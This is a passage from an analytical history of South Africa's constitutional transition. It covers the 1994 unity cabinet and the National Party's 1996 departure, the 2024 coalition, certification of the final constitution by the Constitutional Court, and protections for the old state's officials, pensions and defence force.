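De Klerk had some of the standing of a joint leader. Under section 89, the deputy presidents chaired cabinet meetings in turn, though Mandela had to ratify any decision made under a deputy's chairmanship before it could be carried out. He could also appoint either deputy to act for him when he was away.

Relations between Mandela and De Klerk were often bad. Their worst early quarrel came in January 1995, over indemnities from prosecution that about 3,500 police officers and two former NP ministers had sought shortly before the election. The cabinet decided that the indemnities had no legal force, and Mandela attacked De Klerk over them in front of their colleagues. De Klerk considered leaving the government. Within days the two met and announced a fresh start, but the dispute had shown that when the ANC majority was determined, the NP could only complain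 or resign.

The NP also had a problem with its voters that better relations would not have solved. Section 92 made cabinet members collectively accountable for government policy and required each minister to run his department according to it. The president could order a minister who did not do so to comply, and could then remove him. Yet the NP was the second-largest party in Parliament, and many of its supporters expected it to oppose the ANC. It had to fight the ANC in the municipal elections of November 1995 while its leaders sat in an ANC-led cabinet. The NP shared responsibility for the government's failures, even though the government's successes were likely to help the ANC.

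This problem has come up again in the coalition that has governed South Africa since 2024. Xesi (2026) observes in *When former enemies govern together, who gets to be the opposition?* that former opponents who agree to govern together do not necessarily bring their supporters with them. This was especially difficult for the NP because it could not show its supporters anything it had blocked.

By early 1996 the NP was already preparing for a different role. In February Roelf Meyer, one of its most capable ministers, who had negotiated much of the settlement, left the constitutional development ministry to become the party's secretary-general and rebuild its organisation. The formula kept the NP's place in the cabinet open, and the party nominated John Mavuso, its first black minister, who took a newly created post for general services.

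### The NP leaves early

On 9 May 1996, the day after the Constitutional Assembly adopted the final constitution, De Klerk announced that the NP would leave the government on 30 June. He argued that South Africa needed a strong opposition and called the move an "important step in the growing maturity and normalization of our young democracy". He also complained that the NP's influence in the cabinet was declining and that the new constitution did not provide for joint decision-making by the executive after 1999.

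The last two complaints fit the rules closely. The NP's influence had always depended on the ANC's willingness to listen, and the ANC had less reason to listen as its own ministers gained experience. The final text also ended De Klerk's hope of extending the coalition. If the NP stayed, it would fight the 1999 election as the junior partner in a government it was about to leave anyway, whereas leaving early would give it almost three years to present itself as the alternative.

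The NP also gave up little of its legal protection by leaving the cabinet, because its bargaining power in Parliament came from its seats there, not its ministries. Under section 98(9), for instance, a third of the Assembly's members could have a bill sent to the Constitutional Court before it became law, which took 134 signatures. The NP and the IFP had 125 members between them, so they needed nine more, exactly the number the Freedom Front had. Being in opposition made these signatures no harder to collect.

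The NP's departure did the ANC almost no harm. Under section 95, a party that declined to serve dropped out of the calculation of cabinet seats, and the president could choose the whole cabinet himself if every other party declined. The section did not require an election or a vote of confidence. The ANC had 252 seats and needed 201 to govern. In May Mandela named ANC politicians to the ministries the NP was giving up, and he abolished the second deputy presidency.

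The government had a majority without the NP's seats, so De Klerk had little chance of winning concessions by threatening to resign. Leaving might embarrass Mandela and unsettle investors, but the government would survive.

### A guarantee without its main user

The NP left with almost three years of its entitlement remaining. Annexure B to Schedule 6 of the final constitution preserved that entitlement by repeating the seat thresholds and the formula.

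Under Annexure B, as the South African Government publishes it, a qualifying party that "has decided to participate" was entitled to ministries. The annexure set no deadline for that decision, and it allowed a party whose deputy president had left office to fill the vacancy. On a plain reading, the NP could have reclaimed its places in 1997 or 1998, since it still had its 82 seats, but it never did.

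The annexure kept the president's duty to consult the deputy presidents and the wording about a "consensus-seeking spirit", but it omitted the original's general requirement that the cabinet concur in his decisions. With the NP gone, nobody had much reason to contest the omission.

With the NP removed, the formula should have given the IFP four ministries, but the party had three ministers both before and after the NP left. For 27 ministries, the quota becomes (252 + 43) ÷ 28, or 10.53. The ANC's seats are then worth 23.93 ministries and the IFP's 4.08, for a division of 23 and four.

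Mandela does not seem to have broken the rule, because the cabinet had shrunk. He had closed the separate ministry for the reconstruction programme in March, and when the NP left he merged agriculture with land affairs. That left 25 ministries.

| Case | Ministries | Quota | ANC | NP | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parties, May 1994 | 27 | 13.46 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Without the NP, 27 ministries | 27 | 10.53 | 23 | – | 4 |
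| Without the NP, 25 ministries | 25 | 11.34 | 22 | – | 3 |

With 25 ministries, the IFP's seats are worth 3.79 ministries. The parties' whole numbers already add up to 25, so the IFP's remainder of 0.79 does not earn it a fourth. The constitution set a maximum of 27 ministers but no minimum, so the president could change a partner's entitlement by changing the size of the cabinet. There is no sign that Mandela merged the ministries for this purpose, though a less generous president could have.

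The IFP did not gain a deputy presidency either. The NP still held more than 80 seats, so two parties met the threshold and the rule favouring the second-largest party did not apply. Buthelezi did gain considerable standing by staying in the government. He served as acting president several times when Mandela and Mbeki were both abroad, including in September 1998, when South African troops entered Lesotho.

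### After the guarantee expired

By the June 1999 election, the NP had renamed itself the New National Party. De Klerk had retired in 1997, and Meyer had left to help found a rival party.

| Party | Seats in 1994 | Seats in 1999 | Seats in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 252 | 266 | 279 |
| NP, later New National Party | 82 | 28 | 7 |
| IFP | 43 | 34 | 28 |
| Democratic Party, later Democratic Alliance | 7 | 38 | 50 |

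The NP had left the cabinet to lead the opposition, but the Democratic Party took that position from it. The Democratic Party had criticised the ANC from outside the government throughout and had no cabinet record to defend. This suggests that the NP's two years in office hurt it with voters who wanted an opposition.

The figures do not show whether leaving the cabinet caused the NP's losses, though. Over the same years the party lost its leader and its best-known negotiator, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission was hearing evidence about the crimes committed under NP rule. The IFP stayed in the cabinet for the whole period and lost far fewer seats, but it had a regional base in KwaZulu-Natal that the NP could not match.

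Mbeki, who succeeded Mandela in 1999, did not have to appoint anyone from another party, but he kept three IFP ministers, including Buthelezi. The expired formula would have given the IFP the same number, dividing the 27 ministries into 24 for the ANC, which had 266 seats, and three for the IFP, which had 34. The arrangement now depended on Mbeki's judgement that it was useful, above all for keeping the peace in KwaZulu-Natal, where fighting between supporters of the two parties had killed thousands in the preceding decade. It lasted until 2004, when Mbeki dropped Buthelezi from the cabinet. The IFP turned down the deputy ministries it was offered and went into opposition.

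In 2000 the New National Party, as apartheid's governing party was by then called, joined the Democratic Party in a new Democratic Alliance (DA). It broke away the next year and began to work with the ANC. In 2004 the ANC chose to appoint the party's leader, Marthinus van Schalkwyk, as minister of environmental affairs and tourism, though its duty to give the party cabinet seats had lapsed five years earlier. The party voted to disband in 2005, and van Schalkwyk joined the ANC.

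### The coalition of 2024

South Africa has had a second Government of National Unity since June 2024. It has no connection with the sunset clauses, and no constitutional rule entitles any party to a place in it. The ANC formed this government because it had lost its majority for the first time since 1994, winning 159 seats, and needed partners. The largest partner is the DA, with 87 seats.

The cabinet that President Cyril Ramaphosa announced in 2024 would have been quite different under the 1994 rules. Of the coalition's members, only the ANC and the DA had the 20 seats needed to qualify for ministries, and the old formula would have given the ANC 21 of the 32 and the DA 11. Instead, the ANC took 20, the DA received six, and smaller parties shared the other six. Two of those went to the IFP, which had only 17 seats. The uMkhonto weSizwe Party and the Economic Freedom Fighters, two of the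 ANC's fiercest opponents, had enough seats to claim ministers under the old rules if they had wanted to take part.

The DA has fewer ministers than the formula would give it, but unlike the NP, it could end the government's majority by leaving. According to Global Rift's *The Fight Over Johannesburg Is Testing South Africa's Coalition* (2026), the coalition would hold about 200 of the 400 seats without the DA, just short of a majority. The ANC would then need support from outside the coalition to pass a budget or survive a vote of no confidence.

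That makes the DA hard to ignore but does not give it a veto, because its leverage comes from its seats and other parties can also supply votes. In 2025 the two parties disagreed over a plan to raise value-added tax from 15% to 17%, and the budget was late. Xinhua reporters 白 and 蒋 (2026) report in *南非执政联盟矛盾升级 民主联盟威胁退出政府* that it finally passed with votes from parties outside the coalition.

The coalition was under severe strain in early December 2026. In the local elections of 4 November, the DA won the most votes in Johannesburg, Tshwane and Ekurhuleni, the three big cities of Gauteng, but no majority in any of them. The ANC then made agreements with other parties, including the Economic Freedom Fighters and the uMkhonto weSizwe Party, that shut the DA out of all three city governments. The DA's leader, Geordin Hill-Lewis, responded that leaving the national government was "never off the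 table" (Simelane, 2026, *GNU's future in the balance as ANC-DA relations hit the rocks*).

On 3 December Ramaphosa answered that the decision was the DA's to make (The Straits Times, *South Africa's Ramaphosa says ball is in DA's court on future of coalition*, 2026). He added that the ANC would not be pushed around, according to 白 and 蒋. An analyst quoted in Naki's *'Too important to abandon'* (2026) expects the DA to stay because its place in the national government matters more to it than the cities it failed to win. Hill-Lewis has said he will decide after Christmas.

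## Rules that bound the authors of the final constitution

Guaranteed cabinet seats gave the NP no protection after 1999, so for the longer term it relied on the Constitutional Principles and on a new court that had to certify that the final constitution complied with them. The ANC also needed votes from other parties to adopt the text at the first attempt, but this rule turned out to be a much weaker constraint than the court's review.

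### Why the parties wrote two constitutions

The negotiators of 1993 had not been elected. The ANC and its allies held that only elected representatives could write a constitution, while the NP and other minority parties feared what an elected majority would write. The parties therefore agreed to negotiate only an interim constitution, with the Constitutional Principles attached as Schedule 4. The Parliament elected in 1994 would write the final text within those Principles, and the Constitutional Court would check that it complied.

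Many of the 34 numbered Principles contain multiple requirements. Several were useful to any party that expected to lose elections. Principle VIII required regular elections and, in general, proportional representation, which keeps small parties in Parliament. Principle XXIX required an independent Reserve Bank, Auditor-General and Public Service Commission, and an independent Public Protector, an ombudsman who investigates misconduct by officials. Principle XIV provided for minority parties to take part in the legislative process, but only "in a manner consistent with democracy", so it could hardly support a claim to a veto.

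The ANC also got principles it wanted. Principle I required one sovereign state, so the homelands could not return as separate countries. Under Principle V, equality before the law included programmes to help people disadvantaged by race. Members of the public later objected to the affirmative-action clause in the final text, but their objections failed.

The Principles did not preserve the interim constitution's provisions, with the main exception of provincial powers. Principle II, for instance, protected only "universally accepted" fundamental rights, so the Constitutional Assembly could cut back an interim right that went further.

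### How the Principles were locked in

Under section 71 of the interim constitution, as published by the South African Government, the new constitution had no force until the Constitutional Court certified that all its provisions complied with the Principles. The judges had to check every provision, including those nobody had objected to.

If the Constitutional Court refused to certify the new text, the interim constitution stayed in force with its guarantees intact. The Court did not have to order the government to do anything, which is usually the hardest kind of judgment to enforce. An ANC government could still have proclaimed its own constitution without a certificate, but everyone would have seen that it was breaking the agreement.

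Once the interim constitution took effect, section 74 barred any amendment of the Principles or of the certification requirement. It also barred amendment of section 74 itself, so even a unanimous Parliament could not lawfully repeal the ban first and then change the Principles.

The rules on voting and deadlocks were less protected, because the Constitutional Assembly could change them by a two-thirds majority. It did so on 24 April 1996, two weeks before it adopted the final text. LegalB's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act, No. 200 of 1993* (1994) shows that the amendment put time limits on the steps for resolving a deadlock. It also added section 73A, which set out what would happen if the Court refused to certify. The original text had no procedure for that.

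### Fifteen votes short

Under section 73, the Constitutional Assembly could pass the text only with the votes of at least two-thirds of all its members. It consisted of the 400 members of the National Assembly and 90 senators, ten from each province.

| Party | National Assembly | Senate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 252 | 60 | 312 |
| NP | 82 | 17 | 99 |
| IFP | 43 | 5 | 48 |
| Freedom Front | 9 | 5 | 14 |
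| Democratic Party | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Pan Africanist Congress | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| African Christian Democratic Party | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 90 | 490 |

Two-thirds of 490 is 326.67, so the text needed 327 votes. The ANC was 15 short.

To block the text, its opponents had to keep 164 members from voting for it. The NP had 99 members, and the NP and IFP together had 147. All the parties other than the ANC had 178 in total, so they could block the text only if no more than 14 of their members voted for it. Support from the Freedom Front alone would have left the ANC one vote short, while support from both the Democratic Party and the Pan Africanist Congress would have given it exactly the 327 votes it needed.

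The ANC therefore needed a partner, but the IFP or some combinations of the smaller parties could have supplied the votes instead of the NP.

The IFP did not take part in the drafting. Because the rule counted all members, its 48 empty seats had the same effect as votes against. The NP would then have needed support from 17 of the four smallest parties' 31 members to block the text.

Provisions on the boundaries and powers of the provinces also needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The ANC held exactly two-thirds of the seats, 60 of 90, so it could meet this requirement without help as long as all its senators voted together. The requirement therefore gave regional minorities less protection than it appeared to.

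Section 71(4) allowed a fifth of the Constitutional Assembly's 490 members to have a draft sent to the Court for an opinion before the final vote. That required 98 members, and the NP had 99, so it could have asked the judges about a draft clause without the support of any other party.

In the end nobody blocked the text. On 8 May 1996, 421 members, about 86% of the total, voted for it, including the NP's.

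### What would have happened in a deadlock

The method for breaking a deadlock had divided the parties in May 1992. The rules they agreed in 1993 gave a majority a way round a blocking minority, in six steps:

1. A draft with the support of most members, but not two-thirds, goes to a panel of independent constitutional experts. They have 30 days to suggest changes that might win the missing votes.
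2. If the experts agree unanimously on an amended draft, the Constitutional Assembly votes on it. It still needs 327 votes.
3. If they cannot agree, or their draft fails, the Assembly may approve any draft before it by a simple majority of its members, which is 246 votes.
4. The Constitutional Court decides whether that draft complies with the Principles.
5. The draft goes to a national referendum, where it needs 60% of the votes cast.
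6. If the voters reject it, the president dissolves Parliament. A newly elected Constitutional Assembly has one year to pass a text and needs only 60% of its members, or 294 votes. If it fails, the deadlock procedure starts again.

The ANC could have completed the third step alone, and its prospects in a referendum were good but not certain. According to South African History Online's *26-29 April 1994 National Assembly Election*, the ANC won 12,237,655 of 19,533,498 valid votes, or 62.65%. With the same turnout, the required 60% would have been about 11.72 million votes, roughly 518,000 fewer than the ANC won. The referendum would have failed if little more than 4% of ANC voters had switched to "no" and no other party's supporters had voted "yes".

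The new election would have given the ANC another chance at a lower threshold. If every party had kept its seats, the ANC would have had 312 votes when it needed 294. But the negotiators had chosen the 60% figures before the 1994 election. If the ANC had won 58% instead, those thresholds would have been a serious obstacle.

On most questions, then, the minority parties could only delay the final constitution. Under the time limits added in April 1996, the expert panel and the votes that followed could take up to 44 days. After certification, the president had 14 days to call a referendum, which had to take place within another 90 days. The total delay could be about five months, plus however long the Court took.

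The requirement that the experts be unanimous did not change this. An expert who sympathised with the NP could have stopped the panel from making a recommendation, but that would only have allowed the ANC to move on to a simple majority vote.

Even so, the threat of delay probably gave the NP some influence. A referendum would have set partners in the unity government against each other, and if voters had rejected the text, every member of Parliament would have lost their seat. The ANC had good reasons to prefer an agreement, but the NP could not force it to agree.

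A constitution that broke the Principles could not lawfully take effect, even if 90% of voters supported it. The settlement therefore did contain a veto, but the Constitutional Court held it and could use it only on the grounds agreed in 1993.

### The Court refuses to certify the text

The Constitutional Assembly sent its text to the Constitutional Court on 10 May 1996, and the hearing ran from 1 to 11 July. *The Constitutional Court's first ruling*, published by the Court, describes the hearing as probably the largest in the country's legal history, with at least 47 advocates. Five political parties and 84 private objectors lodged complaints. The private objectors raised issues including abortion, gun ownership and the absence of God from the preamble's opening words.

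The NP had accepted a compromise in the Constitutional Assembly and voted for the text in May, but it could still ask the judges for more, and it argued against certification. The IFP had stayed away from the drafting, but it also sent lawyers, who represented both the party and the province of KwaZulu-Natal.

The judges read the Principles as broad guidelines and refused to consider whether the Assembly's political choices were wise. If a clause could reasonably bear two meanings and only one complied with the Principles, they adopted that one.

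The judges still unanimously refused to certify the text on 6 September. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's second judgment, *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996), reproduces the full list of failures from the first.

The most important defect for a long-term minority was that the draft constitution was too easy to change. Two-thirds of the National Assembly could have amended most of it, including the bill of rights. Principle XV required "special procedures involving special majorities", and the Court found a special majority but no special procedure. The draft required no extra notice or time for reflection, and an amendment could have been part of a bill about something else. The Court also held that Principle II required stronger protection for the bill of rights than for the rest of the constitution.

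The draft also let a simple majority of the National Assembly remove the Public Protector and the Auditor-General once a committee had found grounds such as misconduct. The ANC had a majority there, so in practice it could have dismissed the officials responsible for investigating and auditing its government. The draft did not specify the Public Service Commission's powers, so the judges could not tell whether the commission would be independent.

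Two clauses protected ordinary laws from constitutional challenge. One covered the Labour Relations Act and the other the law that had created the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. The Court rejected both, because Parliament could otherwise have exempted any number of laws from the bill of rights.

Business won one of its two main arguments. The draft gave the right to bargain collectively to trade unions and employers' organisations but not to individual employers, and the Court held that Principle XXVIII required that individual employers have it too. The Court rejected the other argument, that the constitution had to include a right to lock workers out during a dispute.

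The remaining failures concerned local and provincial government. The draft did not set out an adequate framework for municipalities. It also violated Principle XVIII by giving the provinces substantially weaker powers than they had under the interim constitution. The judges called this comparison of provincial powers the most difficult question in the case, because they had to weigh many small gains and losses.

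None of these rulings gave white people a right that others lacked. They mostly strengthened limits on whoever was in government, the kind of protection the NP could still hope for after it gave up its demand for a veto.

The refusal was also a mild test of the Court's independence. Mandela had appointed its judges, and one of them, Albie Sachs, had urged the ANC's executive to accept the unity government, but they still rejected a text that the ANC supported. They also praised the draft as a "monumental achievement" and said that its failures should be easy to correct. The ANC never had to decide whether to obey a ruling against something it considered essential.

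### The second text

When the Court refused to certify the text, section 73A required it to return the text with its reasons rather than rewrite it. The Constitutional Assembly then had three months to pass an amended version. If the Court had refused again, the Assembly would have had one month. If the Assembly had failed to reach a two-thirds majority in time, the deadlock procedure would have begun.

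The Assembly passed its amended text on 11 October, well within the time limit. Parliament now needs the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces to amend the bill of rights. A constitutional amendment must have its own bill, which its sponsors must publish for public comment at least 30 days before introducing it. Removing the Public Protector or the Auditor-General takes a two-thirds vote.

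The NP told the Court that it would not object this time. The Democratic Party, the IFP and KwaZulu-Natal did object, along with 18 individuals and interest groups. They could raise points that the Court had already decided, but the judges warned that anyone doing so had "a formidable task".

The Court unanimously certified the text on 4 December. *The Constitutional Court's second ruling* (Constitutional Court of South Africa) reports that the Assembly had fixed eight defective provisions and that the judges dismissed 16 objections from the two parties and the province. Provincial powers were still weaker than under the interim constitution, but no longer substantially so, according to LawLibrary's summary of the judgment.

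The procedure is open to a democratic objection because, as The Heritage Portal points out, an unelected court judged the work of an elected assembly by principles that unelected negotiators had written. Pallo Jordan had made a similar complaint about the compulsory coalition.

The Court partly accepted the point. In its first judgment, it reasoned that the negotiators had no mandate, so their interim constitution had no claim to be permanent. It treated the Principles as an exception because the parties had made them a condition of the transfer of power. The objection was also much weaker once the Court had certified the text, because the Principles did not limit what later Parliaments could do.

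### What protection remained

The guarantee that the final constitution would comply with the Principles ended when the parties carried it out. Under section 71(3), certification was final, and no court could reopen the question of compliance. The judges noted that they would be powerless to correct even an obvious mistake of their own.

From then on, a large enough majority in Parliament could remove provisions that the Principles had required. Most amendments needed 267 votes in the National Assembly. The ANC won 266 seats in 1999 and 279 in 2004, so ten years after the first democratic election it could change most of the constitution without another party's support. It also led all nine provincial governments after 2004, so the requirement of six provinces was not much of an obstacle. The ANC did not use this majority to amend the bill of rights, and it lost the majority at the 2009 election.

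The courts could still strike down ordinary laws that violated the constitution, and anyone whose rights were at stake could bring a case. Opposition parties could also ask the Constitutional Court to review a new Act, but they still needed the support of 134 members of the National Assembly. The parties other than the ANC had exactly 134 members between them after the 1999 election, but only 121 after 2004.

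The Principles also still had some influence on how judges interpreted the constitution. The Court had certified some clauses only because it interpreted them in a way that complied with the Principles. In its first certification judgment, it held that later courts should keep to those interpretations except in the most compelling circumstances. Otherwise, a later court could adopt an interpretation that would have prevented a clause's certification in 1996.

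### A temporary eternity clause

An eternity clause is a constitutional provision that nobody may amend. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, explains that such clauses often appear after a conflict or the end of a dictatorship. Drafters make presidential term limits, human rights or the country's territory unamendable to protect the basis of a hard-won political deal. Suteu compares this technique with sunset clauses and with postponing difficult choices.

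South Africa's negotiators made the Constitutional Principles unamendable in section 74 of the interim constitution, but that constitution would last only until the final one replaced it. The Principles left most of the difficult choices to the elected Constitutional Assembly.

Neighbouring Namibia, which South Africa ruled until 1990, chose a permanent restriction. Article 131 of its constitution, one of the eternity clauses that Suteu lists, bars any amendment that would reduce the fundamental rights the constitution protects. The article binds every Namibian Parliament, whereas South Africa's Principles bound only the drafters of the final constitution.

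According to Suteu's later chapter *Eternity in Post-Conflict Constitutions*, eternity clauses adopted after a conflict signal compliance with international norms, ensure that governments can lose elections, and insulate political and military elites. The Principles did some of each. Principle II referred to universally accepted rights, and Principle VIII required regular elections. The protection for elites was more limited, since the cabinet arrangement in Principle XXXII had an end date and the pension promise in Principle XXX covered every public servant, not only elites.

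The chapter also warns against expecting too much of such clauses. Suteu's 2017 article gives the example of Ukraine, whose constitution bars amendments that would violate the country's territorial indivisibility but did not stop Russia from taking Crimea in 2014.

The South African Principles had a better chance of success because they had to hold for less than three years, while many of the politicians who had negotiated them were still in office, and because the Court could enforce them by withholding a certificate. But they expired early, so a white South African who worried about what the ANC might do with a two-thirds majority in 2005 could no longer appeal to them.

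## Jobs, pensions and amnesty for the old state's officials

The interim constitution kept the old state's officials employed under laws that the new government could change. It did not guarantee white civil servants their jobs for five years, though South Africans often say that the settlement did. It protected officials' pensions much more firmly than their jobs. It also promised amnesty for political crimes but left the new Parliament to decide the conditions.

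### Where the "five years" came from

Section 236(2) of the interim constitution, as published by the South African Government, kept the old state's employees in their jobs "subject to and in accordance with this Constitution and other applicable laws". Officials therefore still had jobs on 27 April 1994, but the government could dismiss them later if it followed the law governing their posts. Section 237 required the government to reorganise the whole administration "as soon as is possible", which was likely to make some posts redundant.

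The Public Service Commission, which guided the reorganisation, wrote in a report published by the policy website Polity that officials had no guarantee of job security, "contrary to a popular interpretation of the Interim Constitution". The state could retrench them, but only by due process, and they had constitutional rights to fair labour practices and fair administrative procedure.

The ANC's policy papers of November 1992 set no period for job security either. The claim that the ANC guaranteed the jobs for "at least five years" comes from the much later account by We the People SA, which cites no document for it.

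The most likely explanation is that people confused the officials' terms with the cabinet's five-year limit, which was easy to do because Joe Slovo had proposed temporary power-sharing and security for officials in the same article. But in the passage Dixon quotes, Slovo applied a "fixed number of years" only to power-sharing.

ANC leaders may also have given officials private assurances. If so, the government did not treat them as binding. By early 1996 it had retired many of the old directors-general, who headed departments. The Presidential Review Commission's 1998 report on the public service lists a proposal to cut 300,000 posts among the government's initiatives of the previous few years. In June 1998, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *South African government to sack thousands* (1998), ministers planned to lay off more than 55,000 public-sector workers, starting at the end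 of August, eight months before the supposed guarantee would have run out.

### Pay and conditions

Section 236(4) kept officials' conditions of employment in force until a law changed them. Section 237(3) let Mandela rewrite the old public service statutes by proclamation, subject to Parliament's disapproval, so such a law could come quickly. He signed the proclamation containing the *Public Service Act, 1994* on 1 June, three weeks after taking office.

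Section 236(5) gave firmer protection to an official's pensionable salary, the part of his pay used to calculate his pension. The government could not reduce it unless a law on unfitness or incapacity applied to him.

The difference between the two rules became clear when the government merged the central public service and those of the ten homelands into one. Officials in the four homelands that apartheid law treated as independent received more than 100 special allowances, worth over R25,000 a year in extreme cases. The interim constitution did not protect these payments. From April 1995 the cabinet ended the unauthorised ones and brought the others into line with the standard rates.

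White officials in the central service had less to lose from the merger. Section 236(4) allowed new laws to make conditions uniform on the basis of those "generally prevailing" in April 1994. The Public Service Commission determined which conditions prevailed by counting the staff in more than 300 occupational classes. In almost every class, the largest group worked on the central government's terms, so those terms became the standard. The rule did not mention race, but it preserved the conditions of the service that white people had run. Raising the pay of officials on worse terms cost about R390 million a year.

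The employment rules also protected far more black people than white. In November 1996 the public service had 1,175,838 employees, of whom 23% were white. Many of the others had worked for the old state too, as nurses, teachers, clerks or homeland officials. Making mass dismissals easier would have threatened the ANC's own voters and allied unions.

### Pensions

Under section 212(7), if a new pension law harmed members of a fund, the state had to maintain the inflation-adjusted value of the benefits they had already earned. The measure of those benefits was the fund's actuarial liability, an estimate of what it owed each member. The state also needed officials' consent to change the retirement age that had applied to them on 1 October 1993.

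The pension promise was much stronger than the one about jobs. A government that retrenched a 45-year-old clerk could stop him from earning more pension rights, but it could not take away the value of those he already had. The promise also covered a sum that actuaries could calculate, which made it easier to enforce than a general assurance of fair treatment.

The central government's pension fund had about 649,500 members and R51 billion in assets in March 1995, about R78,500 per member. Section 212(6) required the state to provide pensions through a fund. The Public Service Commission took this to rule out paying pensions from each year's taxes, which would have left pensioners dependent on every new budget. Members also had a right to fair representation on the body that managed the fund.

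A team of union representatives, state officials and outside experts spent a year designing a single pension fund to replace the ten existing ones. The unions and the state accepted the team's proposals in October 1995, and Mandela enacted them in April 1996. The merger saved the state money because the employer's contribution was generally lower under the new fund than under the old ones.

In its last years in power, the NP government borrowed to bring the pension fund's assets closer to its liabilities. Campaigners against apartheid-era debt later objected that a democratic government was paying interest on that debt when it needed the money for schools and clinics. Some proposed paying pensions partly out of current revenue instead. But many of the fund's members were black, so cutting its financing would not have affected only the old elite.

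Politicians also negotiated their own pensions. A draft clause in an archive paper from We the People SA (1993) shows that the government and the ANC were still working on pensions for political office-bearers on 23 November 1993, a week after their leaders had settled the main disputes.

The final constitution kept the rule on continued employment but dropped section 212(7) and the bar on reducing pensionable pay. From February 1997, public servants had a constitutional right to a fair pension, and ordinary legislation set the details.

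### Challenging decisions

The special labour tribunal for disputes about the reorganisation was due to close after one year, but the work fell behind schedule. According to the amended text on LegalB, Parliament extended the tribunal's term to two years for most institutions and to 31 December 1998 for the defence force.

By 30 June 1996 nobody had brought the tribunal a claim about the staffing of the new departments. Many departments had not finished choosing their staff, and those that had were keeping almost everyone. This probably explains the lack of claims, though officials may also have thought the process was fair.

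Parliament also made it easier to challenge the appointments, promotions and contracts that the old state's institutions had granted around the election. At first only a minister or a member of a provincial government could ask the review commission to look at a case, and only within a year. The amended rule let any interested party do so until the end of 1996. It also covered people who had since left, so an official could not avoid review of a last-minute promotion by resigning.

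### Who ran the departments

All the directors-general of the old central government were white men. By September 1996, 25 of the 46 directors-general in national and provincial government were black, coloured or Indian, but only two were women.

These figures understate the continuity. People who had been directors-general before the election filled 15 of the 27 new posts at national level. The provinces kept only one and appointed eight new people. Two others accepted lower posts with full benefits, and the rest retired with severance packages.

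The layer below changed more slowly, as the Public Service Commission's figures for 30 November 1996 show.

| Grade | Staff | African | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy directors-general and directors-general | 318 | 52% | 40% |
| Directors and chief directors | 3,639 | 32% | 63% |
| Highly skilled supervisors | 34,904 | 33% | 55% |
| Highly skilled production staff | 557,137 | 58% | 28% |
| Skilled staff | 308,931 | 63% | 24% |
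| Lower-skilled staff | 270,909 | 83% | 6% |

New ministers had concentrated on the few hundred posts closest to them. Two and a half years after the election, the directors and chief directors who turned policy into budgets and instructions were still mostly white.

A White Paper of November 1995 gave departments four years to ensure that at least half their managers were black, a term that included coloured and Indian people. A year later, black people held 39% of the posts in the top two rows of the table. Black managers became the majority by the early 2000s.

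### Why so few people lost their jobs

Officials got much of their job security from staffing rules that the government negotiated with the unions in late 1994. A department first had to consider whether it could use its existing staff in the new structure. It could keep an official without a suitable post for up to six months while it looked for one, and the official could ask to move to a lower rank. The department could retrench the official only after these efforts had failed.

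In July 1995 newspapers reported that all public servants would have to reapply for their jobs. Skweyiya (1995), in *Statement by Dr Zola Skweyiya, Minister for the Public Service and Administration*, called this a totally incorrect interpretation of the plans. Early results support him. Of the 161,691 posts that departments had reported filling by June 1996, 97.1% went to serving officials.

The government preferred to persuade senior officials to leave. From December 1994, those at the rank of assistant director or above could request early retirement if they were at least 50. Later the government also accepted requests from people with 30 years of unbroken service. A department head could refuse a request, or negotiate up to 18 months' notice from someone whose experience the department needed.

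The old career system gave serving officers first claim on most posts that became vacant, which would have kept newcomers out. In December 1994 Mandela also amended the Public Service Act so that the Public Service Commission could set this preference aside to make the service more representative.

In 1996 the government extended voluntary severance packages to more public servants, and many of those who took them were people the public service needed to keep. Experienced engineers and mathematics teachers could take the money and find other work, while staff with few outside prospects had good reason to stay. More than 10,000 teachers left this way, and some schools struggled to replace them.

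Compulsory retrenchment would have given the government more control over who left, but it was expensive. Skweyiya (1999), in *Briefing by Dr ZST Skweyiya, Minister for the Public Service and Administration*, said that retrenchment packages comparable to the private sector's would cost billions of rands. He reported that the public service had shrunk by 10% since 1994, which would be about 120,000 jobs. Most of the reduction came from abolishing vacant posts and moving surplus staff. The cost of retrenchment therefore probably protected jobs for longer than anything in section 236.

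### Did the terms slow reform?

In *South Africa's Senior Civil Service*, Maphunye (2001) argues that the compromises made before the election delayed significant change in the civil service until 1999. He interviewed about 180 people, mostly senior officials but also some of the provincial politicians in charge of them. Those who feared or quietly resisted change were usually white officials inherited from the old government, while newly recruited black officials were often impatient with the pace. This meant that a minister might have to rely on a director who disliked a policy to carry it out.

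The Presidential Review Commission's list of inherited problems fits this account. It includes centralised control, poor productivity, rule-bound habits and poor services for most of the population. Pallo Jordan had warned in 1992 that keeping the old state's personnel would endanger the new order.

The argument for keeping the old officials is that the ANC had no comparable body of administrators, and the state had to keep paying 1.2 million employees while it was being rebuilt. Even with the old staff in place, seven national departments and five provincial administrations had still not finished moving their employees onto the uniform pay scales at the end of April 1996. Nearly every department was short of experienced heads of personnel, and removing more of the old officials in 1994 would have made that shortage worse.

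Merging eleven public services also caused some of the delay that critics blame on the guarantees. Departments could not fill posts until they had designed new structures, and the government did not appoint the last director-general until January 1996. The merger would have taken years even if every white manager had resigned on the first day. The guarantees probably did slow change in middle management, where white officials were still the majority. But the large-scale sabotage that Slovo and Jordan had feared did not happen.

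### One defence force

The new National Defence Force brought together the old South African Defence Force, the armies of the four "independent" homelands, and the armed wings of the ANC and the Pan Africanist Congress. The old defence force was by far the largest, and its organisation shaped the new one. Section 236(8) kept the Defence Act of 1957 in force as the governing law.

Under the interim constitution, members of the old army and the homeland armies kept their jobs automatically, but former guerrillas had to sign an agreement within a reasonable time to serve temporarily or permanently, on normal conditions of employment. The guerrilla movements' lists contained more than 30,000 names, but fewer than half of those people joined the new force.

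British military advisers helped oversee the process, including disputes over rank. Many former guerrillas still felt they were joining their old enemy's army. In October 1994 thousands of former ANC fighters left their base near Pretoria without permission to protest about pay, conditions and delays. Mandela ordered them to return, and the force dismissed about 2,000 who did not return.

Soldiers had no guarantee of permanent employment. If the force had more members than it needed, section 236(8) required the state to deal with the surplus "in accordance with a law", but did not specify how generous that law should be.

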